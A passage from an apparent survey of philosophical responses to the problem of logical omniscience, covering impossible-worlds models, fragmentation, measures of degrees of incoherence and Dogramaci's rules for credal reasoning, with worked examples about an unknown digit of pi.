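Another way out is to attach credences only to sets of worlds that match a sentence, as Skipper and Bjerring in effect do. Elliott objects that the worlds then add nothing to a plain list of sentences and credences. That is true of a model without reasoning, but the worlds matter once people make inferences. Suppose two people have the same list, with credence 0.5 in p, 0.5 in "if p then q" and 0 in q. The first gives 0.5 to a world that contains both premises and 0.5 to a world that contains neither, so one step of modus ponens raises her credence in q to 0.5. The second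 gives 0.5 to a world with only p and 0.5 to a world with only the conditional, so modus ponens never gives her any credence in q. It is harder to say what in their minds could make this difference, which is also a problem for the weights in superconditionalization.

*Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity* (List 2023) keeps ordinary probability theory and changes what the worlds are. Opacity is Anna Mahtani's term for cases where a person has different credences in statements with the same content. Someone who does not know that George Orwell was Eric Blair might have credence 0.8 that Orwell is a writer and 0.1 that Blair is. List starts with a set of sentences and specifies which combinations the person finds tenable. A sentence and its negation are never tenable together, and every tenable combination is part of a tenable one that decides every sentence in the set. The person's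 worlds are the tenable combinations that decide every sentence, and List identifies them with Pettigrew's personally possible worlds.

This answers half of Elliott's objection, because the worlds where a sentence is not true are now exactly those where its negation is true. But List's worlds are maximal, so Bjerring's theorem is a potential problem for them. In a rich enough language, any inconsistent world that the person finds tenable contains a contradiction she could find in about one step. List can avoid this by keeping the language small, and he allows it to include only the few sentences she is considering. If it lacks "if B then C", for example, then neither that sentence nor its negation has to be true in the world in Bjerring's example, and the contradiction remains two steps away.

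List also wants to count a person as irrational if she has different credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", because those sentences plainly mean the same thing. But his conditions allow her to find "Orwell is a writer" tenable alongside "Orwell is not an author", so he needs some other basis for judging her irrational.

Chloé de Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, also adapts the set of propositions to the person. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed that the set should depend on which possibilities the person is aware of. De Canson argues that this leads to insurmountable difficulties, and that the set should depend instead on the person's "subjective modality", which is close to List's idea of what is tenable for her. The example of the digit of π supports de Canson's choice, because the person who asks about it is fully aware of all ten answers but cannot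 tell which of them is possible.

### Fragmented minds

Elga and Rayo represent a single mind with a family of credence functions over sets of possible worlds, without using impossible worlds. In one of their examples, a crossword solver sees four blanks followed by the letters MT. She can spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in "mt", but she leaves the puzzle blank. Elga and Rayo represent her with a table that has one row for when the word is on her mind and another for when it is not, each with its own coherent credence function.

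One proposal treats logical ignorance as a lack of information about words. There are possible worlds where people use "and" differently, so a coherent person can be unsure whether "it is sunny and windy" is true only if "it is sunny" is. A competent person must have this information whenever she is attending to both sentences. But no single credence function has to respect every obvious entailment, so the chain of inequalities does not arise.

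Thinking then becomes ordinary conditionalization. For example, Professor Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true: "((sunny and not windy) or sunny) and (not (windy and sunny) and ((sunny and windy) or windy))". The sentence is a contradiction, but at first Watson thinks it might well be true. He starts with "sunny" and "not windy" and learns how their conjunction works. Next he sees that the first half of the sentence is true exactly when it is sunny. He conditionalizes on each piece of information as he gets it, until his credence in the sentence is 0 and he declines the bet.

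Unlike Skipper and Bjerring, Elga and Rayo can criticise a person's credences as they stand, but their standard may be too strict. Dogramaci gave them the example of a poker player wondering whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart. She has credence 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart and 1/52 in the ace of hearts. The theory requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, though many everyday standards would allow a small error. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simple model.

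Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, raise a more serious difficulty. Knowledge within a single fragment of a mind is still closed under logical consequence, so a fragment that contains a proof's premises and rules also contains its conclusion, however long the proof is. A list of arithmetical axioms and inference rules can be short enough to keep in mind all at once, and anyone who did so would know every digit of π in that fragment. Bjerring and Tang direct this objection at Elga and Rayo as well as at Robert Stalnaker, whose work inspired the theory. Elga and Rayo have some defence, because the information that becomes available to Watson concerns only the sentences he is attending to, not the rules in general. But they then have to explain why someone who understands modus ponens as a general rule lacks that general information.

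Schwarz is dissatisfied with both approaches. He describes himself as a poor chess player and imagines making a move that allows checkmate in two. He asks which impossible situation he was supposedly giving credence to. He knew that his opponent's bishop could move, so it was not a situation where the bishop couldn't, and the same goes for every other step of the attack. He thinks his problem was access, not ignorance, because he had all the information but had not put it together. He considers fragmentation closer to the truth but too crude. People can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows do not explain this.

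A limit on the number of steps fits that pattern well, since a person may manage three steps but not eight. Schwarz would still object to describing her mind as a store of sentences. He thinks retrieval can fail for many other reasons, for instance because she has stored the information in a format that is hard to convert. He is unsure whether any simple model can cover them all.

### Calculating the digit in n steps

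Suppose the person asking about the quadrillionth digit of π assigns a probability of 1/10 to each of ten open worlds. All ten contain the axioms of arithmetic, but each contains a different answer. Skipper and Bjerring's model allows these credences, but it also allows any others.

Suppose the digit is 7, and the shortest calculation that shows this takes N steps. If n is less than N, she cannot raise her credence in 7 by reasoning, even if n is N − 1. If n is at least N, she can add "the digit is 7" to every world, and her credence in 7 rises from 1/10 to 1.

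But her credences in the other nine answers stay at 1/10, because expansion adds sentences to a world without removing any, and every world keeps its probability. The world that contained "the digit is 3", for example, still contains it. Her ten credences now sum to 1.9. Her Brier score has improved from 0.90 to 0.09, but it would be 0 if she also lowered her credences in the wrong answers to 0. Similarly, if she proves only that the digit is odd, she becomes certain of that but keeps a credence of 1/10 in each even answer, whereas superconditionalization would have lowered it to 0.

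Pettigrew's rule supplies what is missing. After the calculation, nine of her worlds contain two different digits, and with a little more reasoning she can derive an explicit contradiction in each. If she discards those worlds and rescales her credences, she ends up certain of 7 and gives the other answers no credence. Combining the views would also help Pettigrew, who does not settle when a piece of reasoning rules out a world. On the combined view, a world is ruled out when the agent has derived a contradiction in it.

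The combination still cannot represent slips. In the model, a person either applies one of her rules correctly or does not apply it, so the model leaves out someone who carries one figure wrongly and arrives at 3. Yet calculating this digit takes a vast number of steps, and such a slip is the most likely way for her to go wrong.

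## Degrees of incoherence and the value of being nearly coherent

Pettigrew, Skipper and Bjerring all relax the standard of coherence for people who do not know all of logic. Other philosophers and statisticians keep the old standard but treat incoherence as a matter of degree. They ask how to measure it, and what a person gains by coming closer to full coherence even though she will never reach it. On the old standard, coherent credences are those that obey the axioms of probability over every logically possible world, so someone with credence 1/10 in each possible value of an unknown digit of π is incoherent until she learns the digit.

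### Measuring incoherence by distance and by money

The person from the earlier example has credence 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C, where C is "A or B". Only logically possible worlds count now, so she is incoherent whether or not she knows what C is. One way to measure her incoherence is by the distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones, which are 0.467 in each sentence. Her credences in A and B would each have to fall by 0.033 and her credence in C would have to rise by 0.067, so the Euclidean distance is √(0.033² + 0.033² + 0.067²), or about 0.082.

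The alternative is to measure how badly a bookie can exploit her. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide her sure loss by the amount at risk, because the bookie can double the loss just by doubling every bet. Suppose the bookie sells her a bet that pays $1 if A is true, for 50 cents, and buys from her a bet that pays $1 if C is true, for 40 cents. If A is true then so is C, and the payouts cancel. If A and B are both false, neither bet pays out. She loses 10 cents in both cases, and $1.10 if only B is true.

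She is sure to lose at least 10 cents. She could have lost 50 cents on one bet and 60 cents on the other, so her sure loss is 10/110, or 9.1%, of what she risked. The bookie risked 50 cents and 40 cents, so his rate of profit is 10/90, or 11.1%. The same statisticians later added neutral rates, which divide the sure loss by the stakes. Each stake here is $1, so her sure loss is 5% of the total stakes and 10% of the largest stake. No other book against her gives a higher figure for any of these four rates.

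The neutral rates are also distances. Credences of 0.45 in each sentence are coherent and differ from hers by at most 0.05. Someone who held them would expect each of her bets to lose no more than 5 cents per dollar staked, and a guaranteed loss cannot exceed an expected one. So her maximum rate of guaranteed loss on the total stakes is 5%, and to become coherent she must change at least one credence by at least that much. The 10% rate likewise equals the smallest total change that would make her coherent, which she can achieve by raising her credence in C by 0.1.

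The choice of measure can change which of two people counts as less coherent. Compare her with a man who has credence 0.5 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.39 in C.

| Measure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| Sure loss as a share of own risk | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Sure loss as a share of the bookie's risk | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Sure loss as a share of total stakes | 5% | 5.5% |
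| Sure loss as a share of the largest stake | 10% | 11% |

He is more coherent than she is by Euclidean distance, but less coherent by every betting rate. She violates two entailments, from A to C and from B to C, while he violates only the first, by slightly more than she does. The betting rates here depend only on the size of each person's largest violation, whereas Euclidean distance also depends on how many credences must change to restore coherence.

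Dividing by total stakes can hide much of a person's incoherence. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain, 0.5 in no rain and 0.9 in a tautology has an incoherence rate of 10%, which comes entirely from the tautology, so correcting the credences about rain would not lower the rate.

### Which moves towards coherence are sure to help

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, ask how lower incoherence relates to higher accuracy. Their answer depends on matching the measure of incoherence to the measure of inaccuracy. For any coherent credences y, let d(c, y) be the extra inaccuracy that someone with credences y expects from credences c, compared with her own. The incoherence of c is the smallest value of d(c, y) over all coherent y. With the Brier score, d is the squared Euclidean distance, so the person with credences 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has an incoherence of about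 0.0067.

Their main result requires an inaccuracy measure that is additive, continuous, strictly proper and convex. Convexity means that a weighted average of two credences is never more inaccurate than the same weighted average of their inaccuracies. With such a measure, moving any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences makes a person less incoherent and more accurate at every logically possible world. The theorem behind the accuracy argument shows that the coherent credences at the end of the line are more accurate than the original ones at every such world, and convexity extends the improvement to the points in between. In our example, the credences halfway along the line are about 0.483, 0.483 and 0.433. Moving there improves the Brier score by at least 0.005 at every world, which is three quarters of the improvement guaranteed by moving all the way.

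Other routes to coherence carry no such guarantee. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the original credences and four coherent replacements.

| Credences in A, B and C | A and B both true | Exactly one true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 (original) | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.660 |
| 0.467 in each | 0.853 | 0.787 | 0.653 |
| 0.5 in each | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.45 in each | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.608 |
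| 0.9 in each | 0.030 | 0.830 | 2.430 |

Only credences of 0.467 improve on the original credences in every column. Moving to 0.9 in each sentence makes her fully coherent and protects her from any Dutch book, but it nearly quadruples her inaccuracy if A and B are both false.

The rows for 0.5 and 0.45 are more surprising, because each is the nearest coherent point on some measure. The first minimizes the total change in credences, and the second minimizes the largest change to any single credence. These are the distances that underlie the two neutral betting rates. So a person who measures incoherence by either of these rates and inaccuracy by the Brier score can become less accurate by moving directly to the nearest coherent credences. De Bona and Staffel point out that one can use such mismatches to argue against either the incoherence measure or the inaccuracy measure.

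Sure losses are easier to reduce. As a person's credences move along a straight line, the guaranteed loss from any book changes at a constant rate, and at coherent credences it is zero or negative. So if she moves halfway to any coherent credences, the guaranteed loss from every book falls by at least half, and so do the neutral rates. Moving halfway to 0.9 in each sentence gives her credences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65 and cuts her loss from 5% to 2.5% of the total stakes. But if A and B are both false, her Brier score worsens from 0.66 to 1.40.

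In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that a person can get both benefits at once by moving her credences in a straight line toward the nearest coherent ones, with distance matched to a convex inaccuracy measure. If she lowers her degree of incoherence by some other route, she may get neither.

### Whether less incoherence is always better

Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) develops these results into a theory of degrees of rationality, on which less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. On this theory, people who cannot become fully coherent still have a reason to become more coherent, which they would lack if only full coherence had benefits.

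This shows that every incoherent person can reduce her incoherence in some way that benefits her, but not that the less incoherent of two people is always better off. A defender could read the measure another way. With the Brier score, a person's incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that any rival credences would guarantee her. In the example, credence 0.467 in each sentence improves her score by 0.0067 at two worlds and by more at the others. No rival can guarantee more than 0.0067, because a person with credence 0.467 in each sentence would then expect that rival to be more accurate than her own credences, which a strictly proper measure rules out.

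Comparing two people's incoherence thus means comparing how much guaranteed accuracy each forgoes. Forgoing more seems worse, just as someone who turns down a sure $90 seems a worse decision-maker than someone who turns down a sure $1. But this is an intuition, and the person who forgoes more may still be more accurate.

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek accepts Staffel's strategy but objects to measuring practical value by sure losses. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be immune to Dutch books, though the forecaster's credences are much better guides to action. He also uses a case from Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and James Joyce. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.2 in heads, but also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in each, yet he should move towards 0.2 in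 heads and 0.8 in tails.

If Joshua moves his credences halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, his Brier score improves from 0.68 to 0.545 however the coin lands. If he instead moves them halfway to 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, he scores 0.89 if the coin lands heads and 0.29 if it lands tails. The score for heads is worse than his original score, but his expected score given the known chances is 0.41. Both moves halve his sure loss relative to the total stakes.

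The nearest coherent credences can also lead Joshua to choose badly. Suppose option A is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while option B is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the real chances, A has an expected value of 3.8 and B has an expected value of 4.6. With credence 0.2 in heads, Joshua picks B, but if he raised that credence to 0.5, he would pick A.

This is less damaging than it looks, because Staffel does not tell people to adopt the nearest coherent credences whatever else they know. As Konek acknowledges, she offers a theory for evaluating credences and says that it does not by itself show how irrational thinkers should change them. But his point about value stands, because credences can guide action well despite a small vulnerability to Dutch books and badly despite complete immunity.

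Konek proposes measuring practical value by how far a person's choices fall short of the best available, averaged over the decisions she might face. He proves that any measure of this kind is strictly proper, given weak assumptions about the averaging, so incoherent credences are always dominated in practical value as well. It is harder to find a single move that improves both accuracy and practical value. For a claim and its negation, he proves that such a move exists if the two measures are similar enough in a sense he defines. Some standard measures are not similar enough. With credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, no small move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both the logarithmic score and the spherical score, another common strictly proper measure. Konek does not fully defend his similarity condition, though he thinks it is no harder to defend than Staffel's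 convexity requirement.

### Coherent methods can be less accurate

Thorstad goes further and argues, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, that people with limited minds often have to give up accuracy to become more coherent. In one of his examples, people judge which of two cities is larger from cues such as whether it has an airport. A simple method checks the cues in order of reliability and decides by the first one on which the cities differ. A more careful method keeps a running tally and picks the first city to get two cues ahead. The careful method is probably more accurate, because one strong cue can no longer outweigh all the others, though Thorstad does not test this. But it can produce circular judgments, as with the following scores.

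| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

City A gets two cues ahead of B at the fifth cue, B gets two ahead of C at the fourth, and C gets two ahead of A at the second. A person who makes all three comparisons will judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. The simple method never produces such a circle.

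This appears to conflict with the theorems. As Thorstad notes, moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy, and, on suitable measures, credences that dominate others are always less incoherent. He replies that the theorems compare states of mind without regard to the methods that produced them. Becoming more coherent usually requires a person to think differently, and the new way of thinking may be less accurate. He traces the conflict to two sources. People use many methods for similar problems, and these can give conflicting answers. Complex thinking also requires them to ration attention, so they may consider different information about the same thing on different occasions. Psychologists have found less incoherence in other animals than in humans, and Thorstad takes this as a sign that complexity reduces coherence. His later paper on the subject, *The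 complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, was forthcoming in *Mind* in March 2025.

The argument counts against advising people to be as coherent as they can. Anyone who values coherence for the sake of accuracy will find it hard to resist, since they have no reason to accept a less accurate method just because it is more coherent. It is a weaker objection to Staffel's evaluations, because someone who notices the circle among the three cities can keep the careful method and repair the result afterwards. Thorstad is open to giving coherence some weight, though not complete priority, at this later stage. But most circles presumably go unnoticed, and looking for them takes time. His examples also involve comparisons and choices, so they don't show how much accuracy someone would lose by pursuing coherence in numerical credences.

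### Learning while incoherent

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that updating by Bayes' rule can make a nearly coherent person more incoherent. Suppose someone has credence 0.25 in E and 0.75 in not-E. She has 0.1 in "X and E" and 0.1 in "not-X and E", which should add up to 0.25 but fall short by 0.05. She also has 0.375 in each of "X and not-E" and "not-X and not-E", which add up correctly. If she learns E and divides by 0.25, her credence is 0.4 in X and 0.4 in not-X, a shortfall of 0.2. If she learns not-E instead, she has 0.5 in each and is coherent. How coherent she becomes depends on what she happens to observe, which seems an odd basis for judging her rationality.

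Enough evidence of the right kind can remove the problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) apply their measures to uncertainty about mathematics in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*. They concede that a person who is unsure of a digit of π is incoherent, but propose that she still use Bayes' rule to learn from computation. In their example, she knows π to five decimal places and wants the sixth. A square inscribed in a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, so a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π, about 0.6366. She treats this constant as unknown and spreads her credence evenly from 0 to 1.

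Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if she keeps sampling points and updating, her credence will almost surely concentrate on the true value and her neutral rate of incoherence will shrink to zero. In their illustration, 10¹⁶ points make her at least 99.9% confident that the sixth decimal is 2, which is correct. The method is hopeless for the quadrillionth digit because each further decimal takes about a hundred times as many points, so the number of points she would need is about two quadrillion digits long.

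### How incoherent the even spread is

For the person with credence 1/10 in each answer about the quadrillionth digit, the only coherent credences are 1 in the true answer and 0 in the others, so her incoherence on the matched measure equals her Brier score, 0.90. This limits the measure's use in assessing her rationality, because a lucky hunch that raises her credence in the true answer also makes her more coherent.

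The table compares her with three other people. The rates are sure losses for someone who bets with a bookie who knows the digit.

| Credences in the ten answers | Squared distance | Loss / total stakes | Loss / largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 in each | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 in each | 2.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 in a wrong answer, 0 in the rest | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

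Dividing by total stakes gives an absurd ranking, in which credence 0.5 in all ten answers is the most coherent of the four. This measure counts only the single worst bet, so it ignores the nine false answers in which a person with those credences has far too much confidence. Dividing by a person's own risk is no better, because anyone who pays for a bet on a false answer is sure to lose all she paid, and every credence between 0 and 1 therefore gets the maximum rate of 100%. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the neutral rates for mathematical uncertainty, but only the neutral rate based on the largest stake gives a sensible order here.

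Squared distance also gives some guidance to a person who cannot locate the ideal. If she has credence 0.2 in each of the ten answers and can see that exactly one is true, lowering all ten credences to 0.1 reduces her incoherence from 1.00 to 0.90, whichever digit is correct. No further change is sure to help, because any other credences would score worse than 0.90 for at least one digit. This gives a cautious person a reason that neither Smithies's ordinary standards nor Personal Probabilism supplied for preferring credence 1/10 to 1/2 in the answer 7. But she has to compare her credences across all ten digits she has not ruled out, even though nine are logically impossible and her actual incoherence depends only on the correct one.

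## Rules for reasoning in place of rules for credences

The axioms of probability and the measures of incoherence apply to a person's credences, however the person arrived at them. If one person calculates a digit of π and another guesses it correctly, both can be coherent and certain of the true answer. Dogramaci thinks a theory of rational credence should explain the difference between them. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* he proposes that a credence is rational if and only if, and because, any reasoning that led to it followed the correct rules.

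### Having support and using it

Dogramaci complains that Bayesians conflate propositional justification, which is having good support for an attitude, with doxastic justification, which is holding the attitude because of that support. Suppose someone reads a study showing that coffee is good for her, ignores it, and becomes confident of the same conclusion through wishful thinking. She has propositional but not doxastic justification for her confidence.

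Probabilism is about the credences a rational person actually holds, so it concerns doxastic justification. Dogramaci thinks the accuracy argument does not establish a conclusion about this kind of justification. The argument shows that credences that obey the probability axioms are more accurate. But believing every theorem is also more accurate than doubting some, and nobody infers from this that it is rational to believe a theorem without any inkling of a proof.

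He takes full belief as his model. A person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic cannot rationally move straight to Lagrange's theorem, but she can reach it in small steps that follow rules such as modus ponens. She must follow these rules, not just end up with the beliefs they would have produced. She need not be able to state them, just as a speaker can follow the grammar of her native language without being able to state it.

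An agent who has reached a conclusion can forget how she got there. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that people never forget their evidence. Dogramaci, following Gilbert Harman, describes someone who believes a claim on Smith's word, forgets where she heard it, and later finds out that Smith is a liar. She is still justified in believing the claim. By the same reasoning, a person who has calculated the digit may remain certain of it after forgetting the working.

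### Clutter and interest

In Dogramaci's version, modus ponens permits a person who rationally believes p and "if p then q" to believe q on that basis. This permission is defeasible, meaning that strong enough reasons against q cancel it.

He makes it a permission because of a point from Harman's *Change in View* (1986). Anyone who believes that birds fly could infer that birds fly or the moon is cheese, along with endless other disjunctions. Harman thought it "worse than pointless" to clutter the mind this way. A person who takes his advice does not infer most consequences of her beliefs, so she cannot also have a duty to be logically omniscient.

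Permissions alone would not oblige anyone to reason, but a permission becomes a duty when a person has or ought to have a relevant interest, such as Kelly's interest in her own safety. Harman credits this point to Robert Stalnaker. Someone who learns that her views have an absurd consequence cannot ignore it merely to avoid mental clutter. Dogramaci does not settle what kind of "ought" requires a person to take an interest, but he finds a practical reading attractive. On that reading, two people with the same evidence can have different duties to reason if, for example, only one of them is in danger from bears.

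### Four rules

To find rules for credences, Dogramaci starts from the axioms of probability and borrows Hacking's idea that logic constrains people only where they know the logical facts. The table gives his main rules. All are defeasible permissions that start from rational credences.

| If a person | She may | Example |
|---|---|---|
| knows p, or grasps a proof of it | have credence 1 in p | She proves Lagrange's theorem and becomes certain of it. |
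| knows that p and q exclude each other, and has credences x and y in them | have credence x + y in "p or q" | Smith and Jones each have a 1/3 chance of a job that only one person can get, so the chance that one of them gets it is 2/3. |
| knows that p and q exclude each other, and has credence z in "p or q" | revise her credences in p and q so that they sum to z | She gives Smith and Jones 1/2 each, then hears of a third candidate with a 1/3 chance, and lowers both to 1/3. |
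| has credence x in p, and credence y in q given p | have credence xy in "p and q" | Half the cars on a road are red and 1/6 of the red ones are BMWs, so the next car has a 1/12 chance of being a red BMW. |

These rules are for slow, conscious reasoning, which can correct the results of quick heuristics. Dogramaci wants them to be infallible, as modus ponens is, but credences are not true or false the way beliefs are. He therefore links each credence to a belief about chance. A person has credence 1/3 that Smith will get the job if and only if she believes the chance is 1/3. A rule is infallible if it never leads from true beliefs about chances to false ones.

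These chances are relative to a body of evidence. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to toss a two-headed or a two-tailed coin next, and we have not seen either toss. The physical chance of heads on the second toss is 0 or 1, but relative to our evidence it is 1/2.

Dogramaci cites work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer to answer the worry that the fourth rule is too sophisticated for most people to follow. Gigerenzer found that people reason well about probabilities when they can think in terms of frequencies. Even young children do well at problems that call for Bayes' theorem if the problems are stated as frequencies.

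Dogramaci rejects probabilism, but he is open to the idea that a creature that followed his rules relentlessly and without error might end up with credences that obey the laws of probability. If people have propositional justification for whatever credences such reasoning would produce, then everyone has propositional justification for probabilistic credences, but nobody has a general duty to adopt them. Dogramaci thinks this lets him keep the Bayesian solutions to puzzles about scientific evidence, as long as people do the necessary reasoning first.

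### Where logic constrains credences

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci builds on Hacking's idea more directly. Hacking's norms apply when a person knows the relevant fact, but Dogramaci requires only that she can know it, since otherwise she could escape a norm by refusing to believe the fact. He also restricts the norms to claims she has considered or ought to have considered.

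1. If she can know p, her credence in p should be 1.
2. If she can know that p and q are not both true, her credence in "p or q" should be the sum of her credences in p and q.
3. If she can know that p is not true without q, her credence in q should be at least as high as her credence in p.
4. If she can know that exactly one of several claims is true, her credences in them should sum to 1.

The axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other standard axioms of set theory. Before anyone had proved this, a mathematician could rationally have been more confident in one than in the other. Once she knows the proof and considers both principles, the third norm requires her to have the same credence in each.

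None of the norms mentions logical necessity, so they apply in the same way to ordinary facts. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed a murder, but not both, should have credences in the butler's guilt and the maid's guilt that sum to 1. The norms also permit doubt about the law of excluded middle, which was Williams's main concern. Someone who reasonably doubts an instance of the law cannot know that it is true, so no norm requires her to be certain of it.

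Dogramaci's norms depend on what a person "can know". He includes conclusions that are one simple step away, such as Kelly's conclusion that she is in danger, and excludes those that need a long proof she doesn't have. But if she could always know whatever follows in one step from something she can know, the norms would end up requiring logical omniscience, as the theories of impossible worlds did. Dogramaci assumes this does not happen and does not analyze the phrase "can know". He could avoid the problem by making each new duty depend on whether she has actually taken the previous step.

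### When well-reasoned credences clash

Dogramaci calls these four norms static, because they concern a person's credences at one time. He pairs each with a dynamic norm, which tells her how to reason. The dynamic counterpart of the third norm applies when a person is considering p and q, can know that p is not true unless q is, and has a lower credence in q than in p. She must then raise her credence in q or lower her credence in p, on the basis of that knowledge. Dogramaci thinks that the dynamic norms entail and explain the static ones.

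A theory that judges credences by their histories can criticise two conflicting credences even if each came from good reasoning, as Dogramaci's treatment of the Linda case shows. In this case, people often think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist banker than a banker. Suppose someone reads a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist, and gives credence 0.05 to "banker" and 0.2 to "feminist banker". Dogramaci is inclined to count both credences as rational as long as the reader has not considered the two claims together.

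When she compares them, she has to use the fourth rule. If her credence that Linda is a feminist, given that Linda is a banker, is 0.9, the rule gives "feminist banker" a credence of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. If she keeps her credence at 0.2, she is irrational. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked their subjects to rank the claims, so the subjects had a duty to compare them. Counting such credences as irrational is an advantage over Skipper and Bjerring's model, in which a person's present credences are never irrational.

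But the two credences count as a problem because they violate the static norm. Suppose the detective examines the evidence about each suspect separately, reasons well both times, and arrives at 0.7 for the butler and 0.5 for the maid. The dynamic norm requires her to revise these credences so that they sum to 1. She could comply with 0.7 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.4. The dynamic norm's goal therefore comes from the static norm, and the dynamic norm adds little about how to reach it.

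Dogramaci gives a reason for treating dynamic norms, which govern reasoning, as more fundamental than static norms, which govern a person's attitudes at a time. A person could satisfy a static norm through a bizarre train of thought, so a theory of rationality must also specify which ways of reasoning are acceptable. This shows that static norms are not enough, but not that they derive from dynamic ones. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, he instead follows John Broome and extracts rules for reasoning from static norms. His theory seems to need both kinds of norm.

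He admits he cannot say in general which of two competing rules to use. A person whose credence in "p or q" differs from the sum of her credences in p and q can change either that credence or the sum, just as someone who dislikes the conclusion of a modus ponens can accept it or give up a premise. De Bona and Staffel's result about accuracy helps the detective somewhat. If she subtracts 0.1 from both credences, her Brier score improves by 0.02 whoever did it. If she keeps 0.7 for the butler and lowers her credence in the maid's guilt to 0.3, her score worsens from 0.74 to 0.98 if the maid is guilty. She may still have good reason to lower only her credence about the maid if her evidence about the butler is much stronger.

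The attention to history is most useful when someone makes a mistake. Under superconditionalization, Bob, the father with the tree swing, should rely on his faulty calculation. On Dogramaci's account, his confidence is irrational because he did not follow a correct rule, even if he could not tell that he hadn't. The account also better handles the case of the person who has checked every step in a calculation of the digit on different days but has never put the steps together. Personal Probabilism seemed to require her to be certain of the answer. Dogramaci's first rule does not permit certainty yet, because she does not grasp a proof.

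### Where the credence of 1/10 comes from

The person who asks about the quadrillionth digit of π can easily show that exactly one of the ten answers is true. The fourth norm therefore requires her credences in them to sum to 1, but no norm on Dogramaci's list requires them to be equal. Like Personal Probabilism, the fourth norm allows a credence of 1/2 that the digit is 7.

Dogramaci gets the credence of 1/10 from a different kind of rule, direct inference, which takes a person from the frequency of something in a group to a credence about one member. In the digits of π computed so far, each of the ten numerals occurs about a tenth of the time. He leaves direct inference off his list because it is fallible. If the person later calculates the digit and gets 7, the first rule on the list overrides direct inference and permits her to be certain.

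So his theory can explain why 1/10 is better than 1/2, since a rule supports the first and only a hunch supports the second. But the explanation relies on a rule that he does not state, and stating it would be difficult because a full version would have to specify which group of positions counts. For example, the quadrillionth position is a power of ten, and only 15 earlier positions are powers of ten (counting the first). No digit can fill exactly a tenth of 15 places, so that group would give her credences other than 1/10.

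The link between credence and chance causes another problem. If chances relative to evidence obey the probability axioms, and her evidence includes the axioms of arithmetic, then the chance that the digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, and her belief that it is 1/10 is false. Dogramaci could accept that the belief is false, because direct inference is fallible. But someone who noticed this argument would know that the chance is not 1/10, so she could not rationally have a credence of 1/10, although that credence seems as reasonable for her as for anyone else. Dogramaci therefore needs a kind of chance that allows for ignorance of logic.

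### Credences held during reasoning

Like Smithies, Dogramaci has difficulty explaining what supports the agent's credence of 1/10. On his suggested definition, she has propositional justification for certainty in the true answer, because she would become certain of it if she followed the rules without limit.

Staffel, in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019), finds the same difficulty whenever people are in the middle of reasoning. Una, a logic student, has credence 0.5 that a formula is a tautology. She writes out a truth table and moves to 0.8, then checks the result with a proof and becomes virtually certain. She knew the relevant principles of logic from the start, so on the usual view she always had propositional justification for certainty. Yet her credence of 0.8 seems rational before she has checked her work.

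Staffel calls attitudes like Una's first two "transitional". They reflect her reasoning so far, and she will discard them as it continues. "Terminal" attitudes conclude a piece of reasoning. Staffel argues that the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification suits only terminal attitudes.

Judging transitional attitudes by the evidence a person has considered so far does not help. In another of Staffel's examples, a murderer plants evidence against Fred. Detective Fletcher looks at all of it and becomes 90% confident that Fred is guilty. Later she notices subtle inconsistencies in the same evidence, and her confidence drops to 2%. Her evidence supported Fred's innocence all along, but she would have been irrational to think him innocent before she noticed the inconsistencies.

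One could reply that reasoning creates new evidence, so Fletcher's credence always fits the evidence she has at the time. Staffel objects that this abandons the natural distinction between having evidence and recognising what it shows. Fletcher learns nothing new about Fred or the murder while she reasons.

*Pro tem rationality* (Staffel 2021) introduces a separate notion of rationality for evaluating such attitudes while reasoning is still in progress. Staffel's book *Unfinished business* (2025) pairs this notion with "pro toto" rationality and devotes a chapter to how Bayesians should model logical learning.

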